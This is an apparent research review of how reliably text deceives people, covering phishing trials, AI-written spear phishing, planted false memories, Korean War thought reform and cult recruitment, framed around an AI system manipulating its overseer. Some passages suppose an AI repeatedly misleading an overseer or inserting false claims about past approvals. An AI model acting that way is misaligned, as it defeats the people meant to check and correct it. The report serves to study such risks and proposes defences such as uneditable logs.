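Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed the logs of 17 simulated campaigns that a large research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff opened 35.2% of the emails, clicked on 12.5% and gave their username and password in 3.0% of cases. The university did not track every step in every campaign, so ratios between these figures are only rough. Most people who didn't click had probably never opened the email, and perhaps a third of those who did open it went on to click. The rate per reader is more relevant to an overseer,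 who has to read what the system writes.

The measured success rate of mass spam depends heavily on the denominator. In 2008 Chris Kanich, Stefan Savage and colleagues infiltrated a network of infected computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its links to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Of about 350 million emails, roughly a quarter reached a mail server. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, which is one attempted purchase per 12 million emails sent, or one per 375 visitors. Neither figure measures the chance that a person who read the email would buy, because the first mostly reflects spam filters and unread mail, and the second covers only people who were interested enough to click.

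Official loss figures have the opposite problem, because they count victims and not attempts. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The average loss was about $33,000, though a few very large losses probably pull it up. Roughly 80 million Americans are in that age group, so about one in 550 reported a loss. The figures leave out victims who were too embarrassed to report, and nobody knows how many fraudulent messages the rest of the age group received.

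### Long tests inside organizations

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study at a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The emails imitated broad campaigns and did not target individuals. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as submitting credentials or letting an attached file run code.

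Ho, Mirian and colleagues reported a similar trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The centre's 19,789 employees received about one email a month, drawn from a set of ten, for eight months in 2023. The researchers counted only clicks.

| Study | Emails per person | Rate per email | People who fell for at least one |
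|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 8 | 5.7% clicked, 4.1% took a dangerous action | 32.1% clicked, 25.4% took a dangerous action |
| Ho and colleagues | About 8 | About 12.7% clicked | 56% clicked |
| Hydari and colleagues | About 10 | 12.5% clicked, 3.0% gave credentials | Not reported |

In Lain and colleagues' trial, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, so a click was usually more than curiosity. The overall click rate of 5.7% understates how vulnerable staff were without a warning, because the company showed two-thirds of participants a warning above each simulated email. Staff who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails, against 3.3–3.6% for those who did. The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, more than the warnings about persuasive chatbots, which cut attitude change by about half. But the company knew which emails were fake and flagged all of them for those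 staff. A real filter would miss some and also flag genuine mail, which might teach people to ignore its warnings.

The wording of the phishing email made a large difference at UC San Diego Health. A request to update an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The standard deviation across the ten emails was about 10 points, or three-quarters of their average, compared with about half the average for the political advertisements in Swayable's collection. The choice of message therefore seems to matter more in deception than in advertising, although the organization may have deliberately picked emails that varied in difficulty. The security team had also set the email filters to let all ten through.

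### How little training helped

Both trials tested "embedded" training, in which anyone who falls for a simulated phishing email immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. In Lain and colleagues' trial, the training seemed to make employees more likely to click. Those assigned to it clicked on about 6.1% of emails, compared with about 5.2% in the control group. The researchers suggest that the exercises may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. The training page was voluntary, so the result applies to this way of delivering training, not to all training.

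At UC San Diego Health, people in the training groups had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group, who saw an error page instead. The benefit is real but much smaller than the 29-point gap between the weakest and strongest emails. The mandatory annual security course did no better, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue, having last taken it more than a year earlier. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached the same conclusion in another large study.

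One likely reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within 10 seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who took training seriously would gain much more from it than the average employee did.

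### Fifty attempts

Suppose an attacker sends a message to 50 unconnected people and doesn't care which of them answers. It is fair to model the attempts as independent. If each has a 2% chance of working, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. This is why phishing pays even at low success rates, and why a large organization should assume that somebody will click.

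The same calculation is less reliable for 50 messages to one person, because people differ in susceptibility. Suppose the 2% is the average of two equally large groups, one with a 3.5% chance per message and the other with 0.5%. At least one of the 50 messages would succeed with 83% of the first group and 22% of the second, or 53% overall. The true figure falls further below 64% the more people differ.

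The long trials give some idea of how much people differ in their susceptibility to phishing. If the same employees had fallen for every email in Lain and colleagues' trial, only 5.7% of staff would ever have clicked. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 37% would have done so at least once over eight emails. The actual figure was 32%, and part of the remaining gap exists only because some employees saw warnings. At UC San Diego Health, the corresponding figures are about 13% for a fixed group, nearly two-thirds for equal chances, and 56% in reality. Both results are much closer to equal chances, so susceptibility to ordinary phishing isn't confined to a gullible few, and most people seem to be vulnerable to some email on some day. Results over eight emails can't be extrapolated to fifty, though, because the easiest targets click early and the people left are harder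 to fool.

In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who had clicked on one phishing email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of this gap comes from lasting differences between people, but clicking itself also seemed to raise the chance of clicking again, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The effect was larger when the next email used similar cues. Hydari and colleagues suspect that failing a test without consequences can embolden people.

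Failed attempts can also work against the sender, because a reader who spots one may report it. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, employees used a reporting button on about 9.4% of the simulated phishing emails, quickly enough to detect a new campaign within minutes. Suppose a sender keeps emailing one person, who each time has a 4.1% chance of taking the dangerous action and a 9.4% chance of reporting the email, and that either one ends the attack. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that the person falls for an email before reporting one is 4.1/(4.1 + 9.4), or about 30%. This is a toy calculation, since the people who report emails are mostly not the people who fall for them. An AI system that repeatedly tried to mislead its overseer would run the same risk of being reported if the overseer recognized some of the failures and a single report was enough to trigger an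 investigation.

### Messages written by language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early trial of AI-written phishing, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested spear phishing, or phishing written for a particular person, by randomly assigning 101 volunteers to four groups of about 25. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of their recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

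The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to attribute to chance, but the 54% is imprecise. It comes from 25 people and is consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 73%. The volunteers were also easier to reach than strangers would be. They were mostly students and researchers who had stated their field and affiliation and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and the expert email offered them work on research projects. However, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity after signing up, so some may never have seen their email.

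In this trial, AI did as well as the experts but no better. Its advantage was lower cost. The experts wrote one email for their whole group. Researching and writing to a single target by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a larger comparison involving roughly 9,000 university employees, found that AI-written emails were as effective as those by professional human writers, and sometimes more so.

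Language models can also help detect phishing. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each email looked, it identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show how often it would flag legitimate mail in practice.

In a later trial, Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Twelve people clicked, a rate of 11% per volunteer or 4.5% per email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. The rate per email is well below what Ho and colleagues found among hospital staff of working age.

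Evidence on age is mixed. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on fraudulent text messages, describes a test in which 4% of people aged 18 to 24 responded, compared with 25% of those over 45. But at the company Lain and colleagues studied, 18- and 19-year-olds did worst, and employees over 60 were among the best. People still working after 60 may differ from retired people, and text messages may differ from office email.

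Most newer studies have not tested phishing emails on real targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, because sending the AI-written ones to their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns. Ratings are a poor substitute for click rates because people asked to judge an email pay attention to what a busy employee overlooks. Click rates for 2026 models on real targets are therefore scarce, and the 54% rate from 2024 is a doubtful guide to what these models can do.

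### A week of friendly conversation

In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months becoming someone's close friend or partner by text before steering them toward a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and then tested the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted daily with two partners they believed to be human, one of which was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

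The AI partner succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partner with 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more. However, the sample is tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which could account for some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced fraudsters might have done better. It is also not hard to get someone to install an app that a friendly acquaintance recommends.

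The result is still relevant to overseers, because it is a rare test of a persuader who had time to build trust first.

The interviews also show why the success of real fraudsters is a poor measure of how easily the average person is deceived. Operators drop people who rarely reply, keep expressing doubts or have little money, and focus on the rest. Their success rate among those they keep could be very high even if almost everyone they first contacted was immune.

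### A false premise and a single action

Expertise does not fully protect people against phishing. In March 2025 Troy Hunt, the security researcher who runs the data-breach lookup site Have I Been Pwned, received an email saying that a spam complaint had led to restrictions on his mailing-list account. He followed the link and entered his password and one-time code on a fake login page. Within minutes the attackers had exported the records of about 16,000 subscribers. Hunt wrote afterwards that he had been tired and jet-lagged. His password manager offers to fill in the password only on the genuine site, so he should have been warned when it did not.

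Hunt's values never changed. He wanted to keep his newsletter running and protect his subscribers, and logging in would have served both aims if the page had been real. Deception generally works by giving the victim a false premise, from which they reason as usual. One way to tell deception from hijacking is by how the victim reacts to learning the facts. Hunt changed his password at once and told his subscribers. Someone whose goals had changed would have learned that the page was fake and still been glad that the attackers had the list.

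Romance baiting comes closer to controlling its victims, who may act against their own interests for months and lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. But they too act on the false beliefs that the partner exists and the investment is sound. Fraudsters work hard to maintain these beliefs by inventing profits and sometimes allowing real withdrawals early on, which they would hardly need to do if they could make people want to give their money away.

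Phishing tests are strong evidence that short texts can get ordinary people to take one harmful action, but almost no evidence that text can replace a person's goals. The most effective email in the San Diego trial failed with more than two-thirds of its recipients. Over eight months, though, most of the staff clicked at least once, so the repeated emails meet this report's definition of a reliable method for that one small action.

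An attacker may need only one action from a target, and an overseer's approval is also a single action. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM study that found phishing was the largest source of security breaches, at 16%.

Since training people to be vigilant achieved so little, UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends two technical defences instead: two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that work only on the correct website. Hunt's case suggests that the second is safer, because he typed in his one-time code along with his password. A password manager checks only the web address, so a better-worded email can't get past it unless the user overrides it, as Hunt did. The nearest equivalent for an overseer is a test of the work that doesn't use the system's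 explanation as an input, together with a rule that nobody can approve work alone if it fails the test.

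## Planting false memories and beliefs

Psychologists have tried to give people false beliefs about their own past, usually through memory implantation, in which a researcher tells an adult about a childhood event that never happened and encourages them to remember it. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell introduced the method in 1995, when psychologists were arguing over whether therapists could unwittingly lead clients to "remember" childhood abuse. They told 24 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall as children, and six (25%) came to report a full or partial memory of it. Loftus and Pickrell offered this as proof that implantation could happen, but said they could not estimate how often it would.

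### How researchers plant a memory

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people. They published their data and transcripts, so theirs is the best-documented version. It had five steps:

1. A parent or other older relative described three real events from the participant's childhood, leaving out traumatic events and favourite family stories. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the child had never been lost there or in any other shopping centre.
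2. The researchers used these details to write a false story. In one, a five-year-old ran ahead to the sweets aisle of a named supermarket, couldn't find their mother, and cried until an elderly woman helped.
3. The participant received all four stories in a survey, with the false one always third, and was told that the relative had supplied them. They wrote down whatever they remembered of each.
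4. One to two weeks later, an interviewer discussed the four events with the participant by video for 20 to 30 minutes. The interviewer stayed friendly but pushed for details, and suggested that more might come back if the participant kept thinking.
5. After another week or two, a second interview covered the same ground. The interviewer then asked whether the participant remembered each event or, failing that, believed it had happened. Only afterwards did the participant learn that one story was false.

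Two people who had not done the interview coded each transcript, and a third settled disagreements. A memory counted as "full" if the participant substantially remembered the event, and as "partial" if there was any element of remembering. Guesses such as "I suppose I would have been upset" did not count as remembering.

The coders found false memories in 15% of participants after the survey, 19% after the first interview and 35% (43 people) after the second. Of those 43, 10 had full memories and 33 had partial ones. One participant remembered nothing at the first interview, but at the second described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the increase came from repeated imagining, which they had trained interviewers to encourage.

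### Balloon rides and invented crimes

Researchers have planted memories of stranger events than getting lost. In 2002, Kimberley Wade and three co-workers showed 20 adults doctored photographs of themselves as children in the basket of a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, half reported a complete or partial memory of the ride.

Garry and Wade later found that a written description of the balloon ride produced more false memories than the doctored photograph did, even though a photograph looks like stronger evidence. They suggested that a photograph limits what people can imagine, while a description lets them fill in the scene from their own lives.

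Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported the most startling result in 2015. They falsely told young adults that they had committed a crime as adolescents that brought them into contact with the police, and reported that 21 of 30 (70%) developed rich false memories of it. Their six criteria for such a memory looked strict. For example, participants had to give at least ten details in total, including some the interviewer had not supplied, and say afterwards that they had believed the event was real and that they had forgotten it.

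Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, pointed out that someone could pass Shaw and Porter's test for a false memory by accepting the accusation and speculating about how the crime must have happened. They had two trained judges recode the transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's rules, the judges again classified 70% of participants as having false memories. Using two schemes that separate remembering from believing, they classified 30% and 26% that way, and found that another 43% accepted or pictured the crime without remembering it.

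Wade and colleagues then showed members of the public some of the transcripts that Shaw and Porter had counted as memories. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers' average confidence that the person was remembering something was 66 for the transcripts that the judges had also counted as memories, and 17 for those they had reclassified as beliefs. A second experiment gave a smaller gap, 52 against 22. Shaw replied that participants are best placed to define their own memories. The recoding seems right about the word "memory", but it doesn't change the finding that about 70% of these people came to accept, at least to some degree, that they had committed a crime. The sample was small, so the 30% figure, which is nine people, is consistent with a true rate from about 17% to 48%.

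### Pooling the transcripts

Studies disagree partly because they define false memories differently. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* by collecting 423 original transcripts and coding them all by the same rules. To count as a memory, a report needed at least moderate acceptance of the event, some mental imagery, and some detail that the researchers had not supplied. They excluded anyone who ultimately denied remembering the event.

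By this standard, 30.4% of participants had a false memory. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it, and 10.4% described it vividly but said they had no memory of it. The remaining 36.2% showed no sign of accepting it.

The rate of false memories varied widely with the method. It was 39.6% when the false story included personal details, such as the name of a real teacher, and 24.0% when it didn't. It was 37.3% when people were asked to imagine the event and 19.0% when they weren't. In studies that used both techniques and no photograph of the event, the rate was 46.1%. These comparisons are mostly between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are suggestive at best. The pooled figures also include control groups in which researchers didn't expect many false memories, so they don't show the maximum rate.

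Personal details seem to matter more here than they did for chatbots arguing about politics, where information about the reader made the arguments only slightly more persuasive. One explanation is that a claim about someone's childhood becomes more believable when it includes accurate details, such as the name of the right supermarket, while the strength of an argument about the minimum wage doesn't depend on who reads it.

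### How many people really remembered?

The psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews have argued for years that the headline rates are too high. In their 2017 review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, they concluded that implantation studies produce some experience of recollection in an average of 47% of participants, but probably a full memory in only 15%. In *Misrepresentations and flawed logic about the prevalence of false memories* (2017), Nash, Wade and colleagues answered that the true figure is above 15%, and that a few short, low-pressure interviews can't establish an upper limit because false memories grow richer and more common with each interview. Scoboria and colleagues objected that an average over strong and weak procedures is a poor guide to any particular situation.

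In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin reanalyzed the Irish transcripts. They split the false story into six core details, such as being lost, crying, and being found by an older woman, and counted how many each person explicitly recalled. People the original coders had judged to have a false memory recalled an average of 1.47 of these details. According to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, 30% of them recalled none with any confidence. Being lost was missing from 20% of the full memories and 58% of the partial ones.

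About half of these people also described really being lost, or having a similar experience, and distinguished this from the suggested event. One said they regularly got lost in the shop. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin explain that after they removed such cases and required a minimum of core details, only five people could reasonably be said to have a false memory.

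The same 123 people therefore give very different rates, depending on what one counts:

| What counts as success | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| The participant said they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 66% |
| Coders found at least a partial memory | 35% |
| The participant said they remembered the event | 14% |
| Coders found a full memory | 8% |
| The memory passed the tests set by Andrews and Brewin | 4% |

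*Still Lost in the Mall*, a 2025 reply led by Wade, defends the method by arguing that people always rebuild memories from fragments, so a false memory should be expected to contain pieces of real ones. It adds that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice.

The 35% figure is too high as a measure of vivid recollection because it includes people who didn't recall being lost. But the 4% figure excludes anyone who might have built the false event out of a real one, which is probably how many false memories form. The 14% who said they remembered the event is a more sensible estimate than either, and it doesn't depend on coders, who agreed only moderately in both the replication and the reanalysis. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, report agreement scores as low as 0.60 for the replication and 0.49 for the reanalysis, on a scale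 where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8.

The false memories were also weak. Participants coded as having one rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for real events, and were much less willing to testify to it in court. After learning that one of the four stories was invented, 85% of the 123 participants correctly picked the mall story, compared with 25% expected by chance. Those who picked correctly must have included at least 24 of the 43 people coded as having a false memory. The choice may have been easier because many of the real events were stories that families often told.

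Other people were easier to convince than the participants. Murphy and colleagues had 1,006 people read extracts from the second interviews without warning them that some of the events were false. Readers believed that the event had happened in 70% of cases where the participant claimed to remember it, and in 58% of cases where the participant neither remembered it nor believed in it, so they were mostly assuming that the event had happened.

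### False evidence and false confessions

People may defer to a parent about their childhood because it was long ago and the parent was there. In 1996, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested whether people could come to believe a false accusation about something they had done minutes earlier. They told 75 students to type letters that another person read aloud, and warned them never to touch the ALT key because that would crash the computer. After a minute the computer crashed, and the experimenter accused the students of pressing the key, though none of them had.

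Kassin and Kiechel varied whether the letters came quickly or slowly, and whether the reader, who was secretly working for the researchers, claimed to have seen the student press the key or said they had seen nothing. The researchers then recorded whether the student signed a confession, whether they later told a stranger in private that they had caused the crash, and whether they invented details of how they had done it.

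| Condition | Signed a confession | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow typing, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast typing, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow typing, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast typing, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Signing is the weakest of the three measures, since a student might sign just to end an awkward scene. Private admission is better evidence of belief. One lie from an apparently neutral witness raised the rate of private admission from 12% to 65% among students who had typed too fast to be sure which keys they had hit. But each group had fewer than 20 students, and they could reasonably accept that they might have brushed a key by accident.

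Robert Nash and Wade later replaced the witness with doctored video. They falsely accused people of cheating in a computerized gambling game, and those who saw a faked recording of themselves cheating were more likely to believe they had done it than those who only heard that a recording existed. In a related experiment with 60 people, Wade, Nash and Sarah Green faked footage of each participant's partner cheating. About 40% of those who watched it signed a statement saying they had personally seen their partner cheat, compared with about 10% of those who had only heard about the footage and 5% of a control group.

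Those results suggest that video is especially powerful, but text can work just as well. In a 2023 experiment, Gillian Murphy and others showed 436 people deepfakes, or realistic AI-made videos, of film remakes that don't exist, with different actors in the leading roles. On average, 49% of participants claimed to remember a fake remake, but short written descriptions were just as effective. Video may matter more when it has to change what someone would otherwise say than when they have no reason to doubt the claim.

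### Chatbots and AI-edited images

Language models can now both write the false story and conduct the interview. In 2024, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery and then divided them into four groups. One answered a survey, another answered a scripted chatbot, a third talked with a chatbot run by a language model, and the control group skipped the questioning. Five of the questions were misleading, including one that mentioned the robbers' car although they had arrived on foot. Unlike the survey, the language model agreed with wrong answers and elaborated on them.

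On the five misleading questions, people who talked with the language model gave the false answer 36.4% of the time. That was 1.7 times the survey group's rate and more than three times the control group's, which implies rates of about 21% and under 12%. Misleading questions therefore produce some false memories by themselves, and the chatbot's agreement adds more. A week later, the people who had talked with the language model held as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

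Much the same team ran two further experiments:

- **Edited images.** In a study of 200 people published in 2024, participants looked at a set of photographs and later saw either the originals or versions altered by AI. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered photographs reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals, and were 1.19 times as confident in them.
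- **Slipping in false facts.** In 2025, 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. A misleading summary increased false memories, and a chatbot that worked false details into the discussion increased them further.

These effects are large relative to the control groups, but they concern details of something a stranger had just shown the participant, which people have little reason to remember carefully. They are closer to Loftus's early work on misleading questions than to planting a whole childhood event. The three studies also share several researchers, so independent replications would be more useful than another experiment from the same group. The studies matter mainly because the persuasion took so little effort. The mall studies needed relatives, trained interviewers and several weeks, whereas these needed one short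 conversation with a chatbot that tended to agree with people.

### From a false past to a chosen action

A planted belief can affect what people intend to do. In 2015, Daniel Bernstein and two colleagues pooled eight studies, with 1,369 participants, in which researchers suggested that people had had a good or bad experience with a food as children. Those who came to believe this changed their eating preferences and intentions to match, and also feeling that they remembered it made no further difference. For anyone trying to influence behaviour, the 66% who believed or remembered the mall story are therefore more relevant than the 14% who said they remembered it.

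The 66% is easy to overstate, because participants were accepting a likely event from a source they had good reason to trust. Most of the 66% believed the story without remembering it, apparently on a parent's word, and parents usually do know more about what happened when someone was five. Getting lost is also common. The Irish study turned away another 63 volunteers, about a third of everyone who began, because their relative thought they might once have been lost in a shopping centre.

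People are less likely to form false memories of less plausible events. When Kathy Pezdek and colleagues suggested to people that they had received an enema as children, none came to remember it, although a sibling did the interviewing, which may have weakened the effect. Researchers can sometimes make an unlikely event seem more plausible beforehand, and Shaw and Porter's participants accepted a suggestion as unwelcome as having committed a crime. Even so, each of these false beliefs concerned one past event and left the rest of the person's life story intact. Someone who avoids egg salad because they think it once made them ill is still trying not to get ill, much as Troy Hunt was trying to protect his subscribers when he typed his password into a fake page.

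The participants' recollections are more surprising than their beliefs. A parent's word is a good reason to believe that something happened, but it doesn't explain why a participant would picture a navy skirt. The participant supplied that detail, then treated it as evidence. A minority of people can therefore be led to generate their own support for a false belief, and they may defend it more firmly than a claim they had only been told. This is the strongest link between these studies and the claim that text can control people, but it applies only to a narrow range of beliefs, in perhaps one person in seven, after repeated contact with someone they had no reason to distrust.

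Researchers disagree about how much these experiments tell us about life outside the laboratory. Szojka and colleagues argue that they overstate the danger of false memories in criminal cases about child abuse. In the experiments, the false story is attributed to a relative and hidden among true ones, and nobody challenges it, whereas a real accusation is investigated and tested by cross-examination. Wade's group replies that real cases may involve stronger pressure than any laboratory applies.

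An overseer's situation is more like the experiment than the courtroom. An AI system that works with someone every day knows many true things about what they have done, mentions them constantly, and is usually right. It could mix in a false claim that the overseer had already checked a file or had agreed to an exception last month. Because the claim is minor and plausible, a busy person might well accept it and even begin to picture the conversation. But unlike a five-year-old's shopping trip, an approval can leave a record. The overseer could settle the question by reading a log that the system can't edit, rather than asking the system what the log contains.

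## Cults, prisoners of war and coercive persuasion

The false-memory studies changed what people believed about a single past event. Much larger claims about influence date from the Korean War, when the American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing", his translation of a Chinese colloquialism for the indoctrination that followed the Communist takeover of 1949. The official Chinese term was closer to "ideological remolding", and Western researchers usually call it thought reform. The popular press imagined a secret technique, perhaps based on Pavlov's experiments with dogs, that could take over anyone's mind.

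### American prisoners in Korea

Chinese and North Korean forces captured about 7,100 Americans, most of them in the winter of 1950–51. The psychologist Edgar Schein described their captivity in *Brainwashing* (1960), drawing partly on interviews with men about to sail home. According to Hamilton's short profile of Schein, he conducted 20 of these interviews himself. More than 40% of the prisoners died within six months of capture, from hunger, cold, illness and untreated wounds. Conditions improved in the spring of 1951, when the survivors moved to permanent camps.

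Chinese officers then tried to break up the prisoners' groups. They separated officers and sergeants from the other men, banned religious services, removed anyone who emerged as a leader, and recruited informers. They delivered letters from home only if the news was bad or trivial, so some men concluded that their families had abandoned them. They gave extra food, cigarettes and freedom of movement to men who cooperated, and withheld food and medicine from men who resisted.

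The prisoners also had to attend a daily lecture and a monitored discussion of it. The lectures were the part of the programme closest to persuasion by text. They almost completely failed, and Schein found virtually no ideological conversion. But the lectures were crude. For example, one speaker told the prisoners that very few Americans owned cars. Their failure shows that a captive audience isn't enough to make a bad message persuasive, but we can tell little from it about how well a good message would have worked. Appeals for peace, which few people oppose, did better, and many men signed petitions.

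Collaboration was far more common than conversion. Estimates of the share of prisoners who collaborated at least once range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. Schein thought most collaborators were trying to survive, and that many misjudged what they were doing because they no longer trusted anyone enough to ask for advice.

The captors also obtained confessions from American airmen that the United States had used germ weapons. Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions*, sorted their methods into eight types. They isolated the prisoner, controlled everything he could see and hear, exhausted him, threatened him, occasionally treated him kindly, displayed their total power over him, humiliated him, and enforced trivial rules. All of this served to make him comply, which doesn't require belief. Frank Schwable, a Marine colonel who signed such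 a confession, said afterwards that the words had been his but the thoughts had been his captors'. The airmen retracted their confessions once free. Possible punishment gave them a strong motive to do so, but nothing suggests that many had believed what they signed.

When the war ended, prisoners could choose whether to go home. About 4,400 Americans went home and 21 went to China, or about one in 210. It is doubtful that even these 21 were converts. Some had reason to fear punishment for collaborating, and two others who refused to go home but later changed their minds received prison sentences. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier among the 21, wanted to escape racism in the United States. Most of the 21 eventually left China. More than 20,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners also refused to return to their own side, after a struggle in the United Nations camps in which anti-Communist prisoners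 often used violence against the others. A refusal to go home is therefore a poor measure of what indoctrination achieved. Chinese officials also seem to have been disappointed with indoctrination, since *Preliminary Report on Chinese Communist Indoctrination of Military Prisoners of War* mentions their doubts about the method after its failures in Korea.

### Inside a Chinese prison cell

China put a few Western civilians through a much more intense version. It had arrested several hundred missionaries, businessmen and professionals, and Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 of them went through the full process, which he called coercive persuasion. He divided it into two phases:

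1. **Unfreezing.** Guards and cellmates wore down the prisoner's body, his ties to other people and his opinion of himself. He slept little, ate badly and sometimes wore manacles behind his back, so that he needed help to eat. His cellmates were Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and believed that he was guilty. They abused him, day and night, until he confessed, but neither they nor the authorities would tell him what to confess to.
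2. **Changing.** The prisoner noticed that his cellmates sincerely believed in reform, and came to identify with one of them. He then began to judge his past by their standards. An innocent letter about a trip through farmland, for example, now looked like economic intelligence for the enemy. Once he confessed in these terms, the abuse gave way to friendship and help.

Schein thought the cellmates were crucial. He cited experiments on conformity to argue that people can dismiss one or two others who disagree with them, but find it very hard to hold out against several who agree with one another. The camps in Korea had no such group. When officers there made an American criticize himself in public, he usually used enough slang to ridicule the procedure, though seeing him humiliated still affected the other prisoners considerably.

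For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 Westerners and Chinese people who had been through thought reform, meeting them in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He described two basic elements, a confession of past evil and a re-education that remade the person in a Communist image. Lifton rejected the idea that the method was irresistible, but he considered it one of the most powerful attempts ever made to manipulate people. He divided his Western subjects into the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. When he revisited some of them years later, the Communist views had mostly faded, though he devotes a chapter to a Jesuit who had stayed converted.

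Schein reports a similar mixture among the Americans who left prison sounding like Communists. Some later wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said, some wavered between the two sides, and some had changed permanently. This last group went on believing that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, even when this made them unpopular at home. Schein thought a change would last if it fitted the person's other values and the people around them supported it. He also thought genuine change required a predisposition, because some prisoners had arrived in China unsure of who they were or what they believed.

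Neither researcher had anything like a random sample, because they could interview only people whom China had released, and some Westerners were still in prison. But a few prisoners came out with different aims and kept them for years without anyone forcing them. Their cases are better documented than most of the ideological conversions that theorists cite as proof that goals can change.

### A weekend with the Unification Church

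In the 1970s some psychologists and many worried parents began to describe recruitment into new religious movements as brainwashing. Their main example was the Unification Church, whose members became known as Moonies after its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. The fear grew after November 1978, when over 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana. Eileen Barker (1986) notes in *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, that the community had rehearsed the suicide several times. Adults killed the babies first, and gunmen shot several people who tried to escape. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17. The number who willingly killed themselves is therefore well below 900, but the exact figure is unknown.

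Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Unification Church for years, and her work is the best evidence on how often its methods succeeded. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011), she recalls meeting Matthew, a Cambridge history graduate who had given up his prospects to sell flowers on the street. Members like him believed that Moon, the church's founder, was the Messiah and were prepared to marry a stranger. Barker then followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left by their own choice within two years.

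Other accounts of her results give figures for the later stages. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10% of workshop guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. The economist Laurence Iannaccone (2006), in *The Market for Martyrs*, gives 5% after one year, and adds that fewer than one in 200 of all those who had visited a centre were still in the movement after two years. If 4% of workshop guests but fewer than 0.5% of visitors stayed for two years, there must have been more than eight visitors for every guest.

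| Where counting starts | People | Share still members after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | More than 8,000 | Under 0.5% |
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | 4% |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 40% |
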